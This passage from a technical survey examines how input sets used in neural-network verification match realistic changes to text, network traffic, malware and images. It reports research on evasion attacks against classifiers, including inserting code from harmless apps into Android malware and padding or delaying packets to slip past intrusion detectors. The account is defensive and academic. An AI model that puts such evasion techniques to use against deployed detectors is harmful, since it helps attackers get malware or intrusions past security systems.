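Interval arithmetic allows all 20 words to reach this value at once, so the shares could total 5.6 instead of 1. The network then multiplies these shares by other uncertain numbers and repeats this in every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, a transformer with roughly a hundred million parameters, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

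The following table summarises the sizes that Casadio and colleagues list for work up to 2023, along with their own classifier.

| Method | Changes to the text | Largest model, parameters | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier on a sentence classifier | Box around embeddings | about 10⁴ | Certain, classifier only |
| Interval bounds | Word substitutions or deletions | about 10⁵ | Certain |
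| Linear bounds or zonotopes on transformers | Ball around embeddings | about 10⁶ | Certain |
| Randomised smoothing | Word substitutions and other word changes | about 10⁹ | High probability |

The 2026 contest gives little evidence that tools can yet verify complete language models. Its leading tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts transformers in principle, but the only text benchmark with a description is safeNLP. Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot that Casadio and colleagues used to rephrase sentences, has 13 billion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the transformers in the third row.

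Size is only part of the problem, since the proofs for transformers use balls around embeddings, while someone who types a prompt can choose only from a fixed vocabulary. If a ball contains the embedding of no other word, it covers only the original prompt, and a proof over it gives a user no protection against a changed prompt. A counterexample inside the ball may also be irrelevant, because it may not correspond to any prompt that someone could type. The ball is a realistic threat model for an attacker who can write numbers directly into the model, but someone with that access can usually do more than make small changes.

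A box around the embeddings of allowed words, as in Jia and colleagues' work, does correspond to edits of the text. The specification still needs an output property. For a classifier, it is enough that one score stays the highest. A chatbot generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change in the first word can alter everything that follows. Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether interval bounds can be useful for tasks such as translation, where the output is also text.

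Verifying a separate filter is more practical. In Casadio and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13b was instructed to disclose that it was a language model, but did so in only 58% of the cases that called for it. A small classifier on top of the 22-million-parameter encoder caught 91% of them. Current chatbots would probably do better than Vicuna, but a complete verifier can also handle the classifier, although the proof doesn't cover the encoder.

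### Guarantees from random and systematic deletion

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a model's internals. For text, a program makes many random variants of the input, for example by replacing or deleting words, and returns the class the model predicts most often. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the model's answer for the original text.

Random deletion shows how such a guarantee can cover insertions. Suppose the program deletes each word independently with probability p, and the model assigns a share s of the shortened copies to the correct class. An attacker then inserts k words. With probability pᵏ, the program deletes all of them, and what remains is a random copy of the original text. The correct class therefore keeps at least a share of

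pᵏ·s,

and it still wins if this is more than one half. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.99, the guarantee holds for up to six inserted words, wherever they are and whatever they say. A similar calculation covers deletions, and a substitution counts as one deletion plus one insertion.

The drawback is that the model has to work with very little text. At p = 0.9, a 100-word message shrinks to about ten words. To allow 20 insertions, p must be above 0.966, which leaves three or four words. The model may still recognise the topic from so few words, but it can hardly tell whether the original message contained "not".

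The program also estimates s from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The smoothing methods that Casadio and colleagues list use between 5,000 and 30,050 random copies per text and allow error probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. That many runs are practical for a small filter, but require a lot of computation for a large model that answers millions of messages.

SAFER, an early smoothing method that substitutes words at random, connects many unrelated words to increase robustness. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, this can lower its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. That paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. The IMDB figure is only about two points above what Jia and colleagues reached with intervals and a small network, though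 the comparison is rough because the test conditions differed.

A filter can also check a message along with every version that has up to 20 words removed from the end, and block the message if it flags any of these 21 versions. If someone appends up to 20 words to a message that the filter would have flagged, one of the versions is the original, so the filter still blocks the message. This guarantee is certain and needs neither a box nor an embedding. If the added words can be anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly. Removing up to two words from anywhere in a 100-word message gives 5,051 versions. Each additional version is also another chance to block a harmless message by mistake. The guarantee covers only additions to messages that the filter already flags, so it doesn't help when someone rephrases the request in words that the filter doesn't flag.

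## Tables, network traffic and program files: features bound by rules

A classifier receives a loan application, a network connection or an Android app as a row of numbers, called features, such as an income, a count of packets or a flag for each permission the app requests. The box is a set of these rows in feature space. An attacker works in problem space, where they have to edit the form, the packets or the program itself. They can't choose a row and look up the program that produces it, because many rows match no working program and others match thousands.

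In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write φ for the feature mapping, which turns an object z into its row x = φ(z). For programs, φ usually has no inverse and no useful gradient, so an attack that works on the row may not correspond to any real program.

### What a real edit has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real edit, including these three. First, the attacker must use available transformations, which are changes that software can make automatically. Adding code to a malicious program is usually possible, while removing code may break it. Second, the edit must preserve the program's function. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the definition relies on tests that compare the edited version with the original. Third, the result must be plausible,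 meaning that it looks genuine to someone who inspects it, and often only a person can judge that.

Finally, the edit must survive preprocessing. If a cleaning program A runs before the classifier, an edit T works reliably only if A(T(z)) = T(z). One earlier attack added permissions to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, but a simple check for unused permissions can undo this edit.

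Even a valid edit rarely changes only the features the attacker wants to change. A new function call needs parameters and libraries, which may have features of their own. If the attacker aims for a change δ, the edited program has the row

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. The attacker generally can't compute η in advance, and it may help or harm the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is an attack in feature space that meets constraints satisfied by every real edit. A sound proof over a box therefore rules out all real attacks if the box contains the row produced by every valid edit, including its side effects. The converse, that an attack in feature space implies a real one, needs the stronger assumption that the attacker can carry out every change the constraints allow. This assumption holds for an image file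 whose pixels the attacker can set one by one, but seldom for a program.

### A traffic record and its rules

Suppose an intrusion detector, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic, receives six features for each connection. The last two are a one-hot encoding of the protocol, with one feature for each protocol and exactly one of them equal to 1. The detector divides the byte count by 10,000 and the packet count by 100, so an l-infinity ball of radius 0.02 allows changes of up to 200 bytes and 2 packets. The attacker can add data but needs everything already in the connection.

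| Feature | Value | Ball of radius 0.02 | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 400 | 200 to 600 | 400 or more |
| Bytes received | 600 | 400 to 800 | depends on the server |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 800 to 1,200 | sent plus received |
| Packets sent | 10 | 8 to 12 | 10 or more |
| Protocol is TCP | 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Protocol is UDP | 0 | 0 to 0.02 | the opposite of TCP |

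Most points in this ball describe impossible connections. Even among points with whole numbers of bytes and packets and a valid protocol, only about 1 in 535 has a total that equals the sum of its parts. Also requiring that bytes and packets sent never fall leaves about 1 in 1,776. A verifier may return a counterexample with 400 bytes sent, 600 received and a total of 1,150, which no connection can produce.

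The ball also excludes edits that are easy for an attacker to make. Adding 100 bytes of padding to each packet raises the bytes sent to 1,400, a change five times as large as the ball allows. Adding five packets also falls outside the ball. If the attack also works over UDP, switching protocols changes two features by 1 each, which is 50 times the radius.

A better specification puts the box on what the attacker decides. Let p be the number of extra packets and q the bytes of padding. The smallest TCP packet usually has 40 bytes, so

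packets sent = 10 + p, and bytes sent = 400 + 40p + q.

Both formulas and the total are linear, so an extra first layer can compute these features from p, q and the bytes received. The engineer can let p run from 0 to 20 and q from 0 to 2,000, and keep the protocol fixed at TCP, with a separate query for UDP. If the server acknowledges each extra packet, the bytes received rise by up to 800, so the range for that feature has to include this increase.

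### Apps that can only gain features

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. Because each feature is 0 or 1, an l-infinity ball around an app's row contains no different row if its radius is below 1, and every row if its radius is 1. If the attacker can only add components, a much better fit is a one-sided box, which fixes the features that are already 1 and lets the others range from 0 to 1.

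DREBIN is a linear classifier, so the lowest malware score on this box is easy to compute. It is the app's current score plus all the negative weights of features the app lacks. This minimum lies at a corner, where every feature is 0 or 1, so allowing values in between does not lower it. In a neural network, the lowest score may occur at fractional feature values, and one must still check whether a real combination scores as low.

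The attack copies code from harmless apps into malware. For each feature to be added, a program finds code with that feature in a harmless app, together with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its parameters. On 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Producing an evasive app still took only a few minutes on average.

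A limit on the number of changed features would be a poor threat model here, because one piece of code can add many features at once and the attacker has little reason to keep the number low. The one-sided box has no such limit, and it also contains the side effects if they only add features. But few useful detectors are likely to be robust on the whole box, because an attacker who can add any number of harmless components can probably outweigh the suspicious ones. A counterexample on this box may therefore reveal a real weakness of the detector.

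### Does training against a box help?

An engineer might still train a detector on changes from an unrealistic box, which take little compute to generate, and hope that it also withstands real edits. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined this in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It found that training on unrealistic examples can protect a model against realistic attacks only under specific conditions. Success in one domain is therefore weak evidence for another, and the detector still needs to be tested with real edits.

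The traffic record suggests why results might vary. Training on the ball of radius 0.02 may make a detector insensitive to the number of bytes sent, which would also help against 1,000 bytes of padding. But it could just as well make the detector robust only to changes of up to 200 bytes, or make it robust to inconsistent totals that no attacker can produce.

Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, tested whether local robustness helps a detector recognise attacks in traffic from a different source. They trained small networks to detect denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests or tie up its connections. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On traffic from the new source, a network with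 ordinary training scored about 0.56, and one that they verified as locally robust at radius 0.1 around each input point scored only 0.58. Training on examples generated from rules about the traffic raised the score to between 0.91 and 0.95.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found a similar gap for attack families left out of training. It set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless connections. For a random forest, the detection rate under the worst attack tried, with changes of up to 0.2, was 23.5 percentage points higher than the rate on unseen families. For a transformer, it was 71.8 points higher. Since a detection rate cannot exceed 100%, the transformer detected at most 28.2% of the unseen attacks on average. Robustness on a box is still useful against small changes to a known attack, but it is a poor estimate of how well a detector handles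 a new one.

Training can instead use only changes that obey the rules. Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, proposes this for a transformer that takes tables of network connections as input. The paper assumes an attacker who changes a few features and must respect the protocol and the valid ranges. Mukhef also points out that the field has no standard test of robustness under such constraints, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

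### Intrusion detectors and boxes built from rules

Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues apply interval bound propagation to intrusion detection in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*. The computation is the same as for images, but choosing the bounds takes more effort because it requires knowing which connections can occur.

The choice of features can make this easier. Many detectors use statistical summaries of a connection. In *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) explain that attacks on such summaries usually ignore the rules of valid traffic. For verification, they instead used the size, direction, flags and timing of each of the first packets, along with the protocol and the time since the last connection between the same two addresses. They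 avoided combining strongly dependent features, such as the mean and deviation of packet size.

Their specifications fix some coordinates and give ranges for others. A normal web connection starts with an outgoing packet of 52 bytes, a reply of 52 bytes and an outgoing packet of 40 bytes, so the specification fixes these sizes, directions and flags. Other sizes and delays have lower and upper bounds. One rule requires packets 5 to 10 to total more than 400 bytes, a linear constraint that no single box can represent.

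Packet direction has only two values, but ten packets have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible direction patterns, and checking them all takes a lot of computation. Flood and colleagues kept four common patterns, which cover about 60% of the malicious training data, and reduced the number of checks to 16. The proof doesn't apply to attacks with other patterns.

Flood and colleagues also used counterexamples to find missing rules. For example, if a specification for harmless traffic leaves the duration unbounded, the verifier may find that the neural network classifies connections with negative durations as malicious. They then added the missing bound and ran the verifier again, and some specifications needed more than 40 corrections. Each new bound needs a justification based on how computer networks operate, because anyone can make a property provable by excluding every input that violates it.

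Verifying all the specifications for a network of about 44,000 parameters took roughly eight minutes. Verifying one specification took 41 seconds at that size and about five and a half hours for a network with 2.8 million parameters.

The verified attack specifications covered 83% of the denial-of-service connections in the test data and 57% of the attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a remote login service. The complete set, including specifications the verifier had not proved, covered 100% of both. This full coverage is less impressive because one rule classifies everything that isn't a well-formed web connection as malicious. As printed, the rule would also apply to a harmless lookup of a web address over UDP. The specifications for harmless traffic covered only 2.2% of harmless connections in the denial-of-service test and 0.1% in the SSH test, so the proofs give little assurance about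 false alarms.

### A box that only grows

For attacks that steal data from a database, Flood and colleagues built one-sided boxes around individual connections. They assumed that the attacker can delay packets, pad them and switch on unimportant flags, but can't change the server's packets or reverse any of these edits. About 12 of the first 26 packets belong to the attacker, so about 36 features can change. Each query let up to 16 of them rise from their original values, each up to a limit, and fixed everything else.

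Evasive connections appeared once features could rise by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Delaying packets worked best, padding needed much larger changes, and changing flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per connection on a laptop. These results apply to one detector, whose F1 score was only 0.81 before any attack, but they show a specific weakness that an engineer can try to fix.

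Flood and colleagues treat every counterexample from these boxes as traffic an attacker could produce. That assumption is more plausible here than for an l-infinity ball, but the boxes leave out side effects. For example, a padded request might change the server's reply, which the box keeps fixed. Replaying the edited traffic against a real server would show whether the attack still works and whether the detector receives the predicted features.

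A certification method that ignores features' valid ranges can return a meaningless radius. Flood and colleagues also tried BARS, which uses randomised smoothing to certify intrusion detectors. On their network, BARS mostly pushed features below 0, and clipping them back to the valid range removed most of the effect. The certified radii were far above 1, although no feature can change by more than 1.

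### The malware benchmark

Neither Kaulen and colleagues in 2025 nor Ladner and colleagues in 2026 describe the input sets of malbeware, the verification contest's malware benchmark. The 2025 report lists only networks with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, some of them in convolutional layers, and about 4,000 inputs. That input count would fit a common method that turns a program's bytes into a greyscale image, since a 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, but one would have to check the benchmark's files to know.

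An l-infinity ball over such pictures would be even less realistic than one over photographs. On Intel processors, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so a change of one level, invisible in the picture, can reverse a decision in the program. Changing thousands of bytes this way would almost certainly break the program. But inserting a single byte near the start usually moves the picture far outside the ball, as adding a word does with a sentence.

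Many programs still work after someone appends bytes to the end of the file. If the image made from the file has unused space there, a box can fix the original bytes and let each position in that space range from 0 to 255. If the whole file is instead shrunk to fit the image, appended bytes change the scale and can affect every pixel. The box must then be defined on the bytes before resizing, with a separate query for each file length.

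### When different bounds are enough

A box fits a table well if the attacker can change each free feature without affecting the others. Each feature's interval can then have its own width, to reflect its units and how hard it is to change. Features the attacker can't change stay fixed, and features the attacker can only increase have intervals that start at their current values. A feature with a few categories needs one query per allowed value. A whole-number feature can usually have an ordinary interval, but if the verifier finds a counterexample with 10.4 packets, the network has to be checked at 10 and 11.

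Features computed from other features need more care. An extra layer can compute a sum, as in the traffic record, but a ratio is harder because many verifiers don't support division. Suppose a loan form includes debts of 10,000 to 12,000, an income of 40,000 to 50,000 and the ratio of debts to income, which must then lie between 0.2 and 0.3. A box with these three ranges contains every consistent form, but it also contains inconsistent ones, such as a form with debts of 10,000, an income of 50,000 and a ratio of 0.3, where the correct ratio is 0.2.

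As with the two sensors, the engineer can reduce the excess by dividing the income range into narrower intervals. With incomes from 40,000 to 41,000, for instance, the ratio lies between about 0.24 and 0.3.

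## Input sets that are not boxes

Splitting a box into narrower boxes reduces its excess, but a different shape can sometimes remove the excess entirely. Using another shape usually takes more computation, because minimizing a linear function is easier over a box than over most other shapes.

### Linear constraints and zonotopes

A polytope is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities, such as a box with some corners cut off. For the two sensors that measure the same quantity, the constraint |r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1 cuts corners off the square and leaves exactly the readings that can occur. With more sensors, one such constraint per pair is enough, because any readings in the box that all lie within 1 of each other are consistent with some value of q. Five sensors form ten pairs, so ten constraints reduce the box to the possible readings, which fill 0.03% of its volume.

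A verifier can include such a constraint through a multiplier, as it does when it splits on a ReLU. Suppose the network raises an alarm when s = r₁ − r₂ − 2 is positive. On the square, s can be as high as 9. Where the constraint holds, r₁ − r₂ − 1 is never positive, so subtracting it from s gives an upper bound on s. This bound is −1 everywhere, so the alarm stays off wherever the constraint holds. In a real network the verifier has to search for good multipliers or solve a linear program, and each constraint adds computation.

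A zonotope avoids most of this cost. It has a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, gₘ, called generators, and contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1.

The possible sensor readings form a zonotope:

r₁ = 5 + 5a₁ + 0.5a₂, r₂ = 5 + 5a₁ + 0.5a₃.

Here a₁ determines the true quantity, and a₂ and a₃ determine the two errors. A zonotope is therefore what a linear layer produces from a box. An engineer can put that layer in front of the network and use any box verifier, as with the traffic record in the previous section. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent the possible outputs of three generators that share a 200-megawatt line, where the constraint cuts off only one corner of the cube.

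Star sets are more general because they add linear constraints on the aᵢ and can represent any polytope. According to Ladner and colleagues, nnenum, NNV and n2v compute with star sets, while CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. But the sets a tool uses internally don't determine which specifications it can read. α,β-CROWN scored highest on all six benchmarks in the 2026 contest's extended track, including the four that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Vibecheck and PyRAT also entered all of them. Since those four have no published description, the scores are only indirect evidence that a tool accepts arbitrary linear constraints on the input. The two-sensor example is a good test query, because the tool should find a counterexample without the constraint and prove the property with it.

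### Relations between two inputs

Monotonicity requires that a larger input never give a smaller output, so it is a property of pairs of inputs. Some NN4Sys specifications require it of networks that estimate how many records a database query returns. The remaining-life benchmark from Collins Aerospace includes a local version of this requirement, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.

To verify a VNN-LIB 2.0 query with two copies of a network, the verifier needs to keep track of what the copies share. Take the network N(x) = 3x and two inputs x ≤ x′ between 0 and 1. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, both outputs range from 0 to 3, so it can only conclude that N(x′) − N(x) is at least −3. If it instead writes x′ as x + d, with d from 0 to 1, the difference is 3d, which is never negative.

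The pair (x, d) again lies in a box, but x + d can reach 2 in this box. Unless the query also requires x + d ≤ 1, a counterexample may use an x′ outside the permitted range. PyRAT's developers credit their "relational zonotopic domains" with making such queries possible. The main drawback is that the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network. CORA entered only two benchmarks in the extended track, the monotonic and isomorphic versions of ACAS Xu, and earned 158 of 200 possible points.

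Other properties compare an output with its input. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) considers a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction. The predicted state must never have more energy than the current one, and energy depends on the square of the angular speed. The paper's method encloses the quadratic property in a convex set and solves an optimisation problem over it. The method is sound but incomplete.

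Their method still uses a box as its input set, which is a poor fit for the pendulum. The pendulum's horizontal and vertical coordinates lie on a circle, so almost every point in a box over the two is a position the pendulum can't reach. A box over the angle would avoid this, with an extra layer to compute the coordinates from the angle.

### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

A controller can be safe even if the system leaves the box of states it started in. Suppose each control step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin and moves it 10% closer. The state (1, 1), a corner of the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, moves to about (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. But because every step brings the state closer to the origin, a state that starts inside a disc centred on the origin never leaves it.

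The squared distance is a Lyapunov function here, a function V that is positive away from the target and decreases as the system moves. If the verifier proves that V decreases at every state in a level set {x : V(x) ≤ c}, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The verifier analyses only a single step, so it avoids the excess that builds up over many steps in closed-loop verification.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses rings, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leave out the states closest to the target. Near the target, V is close to zero before and after the step, so a small error in the bounds can prevent a proof. If the ring extends beyond a face of the box around it, the verifier never checks the part outside. An engineer can rule this out by proving that V is at least c₂ on every face, which takes 12 extra queries for the benchmark's six inputs.

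According to Ladner and colleagues, this benchmark replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate its motion. This makes verification easier, but the proof applies only to the approximation. A claim about the drone would also require bounding the approximation error and showing that V decreases by more than that error could change it.

### A few pixels anywhere in the image

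An l0 ball contains every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels, and those pixels can take any value. For a 32 by 32 colour photograph and k = 3, it is a union of 178,433,024 boxes, one for each choice of three pixels, with nine free values in each box. At a thousand proofs per second, checking them one by one would take about two days per image. The bounding box of the union contains every possible image, because any pixel may be among the three, so it is useless for verification.

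The minimum of a linear function over the l0 ball is still easy to compute. The verifier computes how much each pixel could lower the function and adds the k largest amounts. Suppose one pixel can lower it by 5 and each of the other 1,023 by 1. With k = 3 the function can fall by 7, whereas over the bounding box it could fall by 1,028.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, describe the convex hull of the $\ell_0$ ball, the smallest convex set containing every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. For a greyscale image, they measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The hull contains the valid images for which these fractions add up to at most k. With k = 3, that includes images in which 30 pixels each move a tenth of the way to black or white.

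If the values may also leave the valid range, the result is a larger polytope. With many pixels, its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but the function above can now fall by 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 7. Volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a set works in a verifier.

A single bound over the whole ball is usually too loose for larger k, so few-pixel verifiers also divide the problem. They use a covering design, a collection of larger pixel groups in which every set of k pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} cover all six pairs from four pixels, so three proofs replace six. A group of 50 pixels contains 19,600 sets of three, so covering every set of three in a 32 by 32 image takes at least 9,104 such groups. Real designs need more because the groups overlap.

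*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how earlier tools use these groups. Calzone lets every pixel in a group vary freely and tries to verify the resulting box. If this fails, it covers the group with smaller ones or, if the group has exactly k pixels, passes it to a mixed-integer solver. Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows groups of different sizes. It chooses between coverings by predicting their group sizes, without building each one, and then generates groups as needed to save memory. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box for each group with their tighter bound, which made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

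FocusBranch can also start from small groups and allow some of the changed pixels to lie outside them. If the bound is too loose, it adds a pixel to the group and tries again. Before it starts, it tests a sample of groups to estimate which approach will be fastest. With five changed pixels and 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bound and 100 for the original CoVerD.

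Those cases leave out about 320 correctly classified images for which an attack on at most five pixels was already known. The cases come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are small and grey. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried ten images with three changed pixels. Five remained after similar filtering, and they verified four of those. The method therefore still takes a lot of computation for colour photographs, even small ones.

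The l0 ball realistically models a camera with a few faulty pixels in unknown places. It also suits text when an attacker may replace only a few words. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that each word then corresponds to a pixel, and the bounding box of its substitutes' embeddings to the pixel's range. This gives tighter bounds than the boxes of Jia and colleagues, which let every word change at once, but it covers fewer texts.

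### Reusing proofs

The boxes for one image often lead to similar values inside the network, so a verifier may be able to reuse part of one proof in another. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine how much time this saves. The verifier stores a template, a box of values after some layer for which it has already proved the property. If a new query's values at that layer lie inside the template, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 3, a match saves four sevenths of the work. If 80% of the queries match, the total saving is about 46%, minus the time to build the template and compare each query with it.

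Whether queries match depends heavily on how the network was trained. If different queries leave different ReLUs unstable, a template that contains all the queries must leave all of those ReLUs unstable, and its bounds may become too loose for a proof. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, no query matched. On the networks where matches were rare, an earlier method that always uses templates slowed verification by up to 14%.

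Das and colleagues therefore built FastCert, which tries 200 sample queries first and uses templates only where they are likely to save time. It was at best 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates, but on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method. Proof sharing is useful with covering designs, but it helps much less than a better way of dividing the l0 ball.

### Patches

A patch attack can change every pixel inside one rectangle, and the attacker chooses where to put the rectangle. A 5 by 5 patch fits on a 32 by 32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Each position gives a box in which 25 pixels can vary, or 75 values if the image is in colour. A verifier can check all 784 boxes, and these proofs also cover every smaller patch.

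Larger windows reduce the number of proofs, much as a covering design does. A 6 by 6 window contains four positions of the 5 by 5 patch, so 14 × 14 = 196 windows cover every patch position. Each proof is harder because 36 pixels vary instead of 25. If the proof for a window fails, the verifier can check its four patch positions separately.

Certified patch defences make such guarantees easier to obtain. Some train the network on bounds for the possible patch positions. Das and colleagues took three networks trained this way and tested them on boxes from Calzone's covering designs, where the free pixels can lie anywhere. On CIFAR-10, an incomplete verifier proved 85% to 98% of the boxes for these networks, compared with 54% for standard training. On MNIST, the network with standard training did best, at 97%. The networks also differ in size, so the evidence that patch training helps against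 scattered changes is weak.

Other defences change how the system classifies an image. For example, the program can run the network separately on each of the 32 possible vertical bands that are four pixels wide, count each prediction as a vote, and choose the class with the most votes (bands that reach the right edge continue on the left). A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands. Switching eight votes from the correct class to a rival reduces the lead by 16, so the correct class is safe if it leads by more than 16 votes. This guarantee needs no verifier and holds for a patch of any height, but each classification takes 32 runs, and each run uses only an eighth of the image. Deng and colleagues say that similar methods for few-pixel changes give strong guarantees but make classification much slower.

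The contest's traffic-sign patch benchmark, CCTSDB Yolo, has 39 instances and two networks of about 100,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues list only two varying inputs and don't describe the property. Two inputs are too few for a patch whose colours can change, but they would fit a patch with a fixed picture and a variable position. In that case the benchmark covers only one sticker design. If the patch can only move by whole pixels, running the network at every position would settle the question without a verifier.

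The patch set models a sticker on a road sign much better than a per-pixel radius does, but it assumes that the rest of the photograph does not change. The sign appears at different sizes and angles as a car moves, so an engineer would have to combine the patch with a parameter box over the camera's position, which would multiply the number of proofs.

### Total change and moving brightness

An l2 ball limits the total change to an image, so it describes random noise better than a box does. In the earlier example of camera noise with a standard deviation of four levels, the pixel box of radius 8/255 contained almost none of the noisy copies. The l2 length of this noise is almost always close to √3072 × 4/255 ≈ 0.87, so a ball of radius 0.9 contains more than 99% of the copies.

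The ball also contains images in which a single value changes by 0.9, which this noise would never produce. A network may handle the noise well and still fail the property because of such images. Bound propagation can use the dual-norm formula for an l2 ball, but as explained earlier, clipping makes that bound looser and the ball can't be split into smaller balls.

A Wasserstein ball limits the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves, usually after scaling the image so that its total brightness is 1. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel is then a change of size 1, and so is moving a tenth of its brightness by ten pixels. An l-infinity ball large enough to include such a shift of a black-and-white edge includes every possible image.

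To verify a Wasserstein ball, one can treat the amounts that flow between neighbouring pixels as the inputs. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 3,968 such flows, counting both directions. If distance is measured along the pixel grid, the smallest value of a linear function c·x over a ball of radius ε is at least

c·x₀ − ε·max|cᵢ − cⱼ|,

where the maximum is over neighbouring pixels. The formula assumes that the whole budget goes to the single most harmful move, even if that pixel doesn't have enough brightness to give. A linear program over the flows can take this limit into account, at a higher cost.

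A Wasserstein set suits small distortions of shape, but it leaves out the dimming caused by a passing cloud because the total brightness stays fixed. It also allows brightness to move in any pattern, whereas a camera movement shifts the whole picture together, so a parameter box is more precise for a simple shift or rotation. Ladner and colleagues don't mention Wasserstein sets in any of their benchmark descriptions.

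### Sets that the network defines itself

None of the sets so far depend on the network. Geng and colleagues found that boxes around MNIST training images covered none of the test images, and proposed using the activations of the network's ReLUs to define the input set instead. A neural activation pattern lists some units that must be active and others that must be inactive. The input set contains every image that produces this pattern, however far it is from any training image.

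To build a pattern for the digit 7, for example, a program runs the network on all training images of a 7 and counts how often each unit is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a unit to be active if it was active for at least 99% of these images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. Lowering the threshold adds units to the pattern, which makes the input set smaller. The table adds up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

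| Threshold δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

The verifier has to prove that the network gives the same class to every input that follows the pattern. The pattern makes this easier because it fixes some ReLUs that the verifier would otherwise need to split. Geng and colleagues used Marabou with little or no change, and report that a verified pattern covers up to 84% of the test images. This figure probably refers to the digit 1 at a threshold of 0.99, where 959 of 1,135 images follow the pattern.

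They also combined patterns with l-infinity balls and could verify radii up to ten times larger on CIFAR-10. This doesn't make the network ten times as robust to an attacker, who has no reason to keep to the pattern. An adversarial example that switches a unit listed in the pattern is outside the combined set, even if it is very close to the original image.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns with as few units as possible, because removing a unit can only enlarge the input set. Their basic method drops one unit at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the property still holds. In a region of ACAS Xu inputs where the right advisory is "weak left", boxes around three points covered 4.23% of the region, and one pattern shared by the same points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing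 unnecessary units raised this to 32.43%. Calling the verifier repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so they also use adversarial examples to estimate which units matter. They apply this to VGG-19, a large image classifier, but current verifiers can't prove the resulting patterns.

The main objection is that the specification comes from the network itself. If the network processes some 7s as though they were 1s, those images can follow the pattern for 1, and the verifier will correctly prove that the network classifies them as 1s. The ambiguous 7 mentioned earlier follows the verified pattern for 1. A box around a photograph at least starts from a label that a person chose. Retraining the network also changes the pattern, so proofs for two versions may cover different images.

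Defenders can reply that nobody knows how to define a handwritten 7 without examples, and that a box around one example is a very narrow definition. The 2024 paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning where they can't write down a definition. That is a good reason to learn input sets from data, but not to use the network under test to decide which images belong together. Running the network on a new image already gives its class, so the proof adds only that all other images with the same pattern get the same class. A person still has to check whether those images show the same thing.

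## Testing a box against real variation and reading a verified result

Before running a verifier, an engineer can measure the input set's coverage, which is the share of realistic variants of an input that fall inside the set. This requires recordings of real inputs and a few comparisons, and it works for pixel boxes, sensor ranges and transformation parameters. The generalisability of the text boxes is the same kind of measure.

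### Measuring coverage

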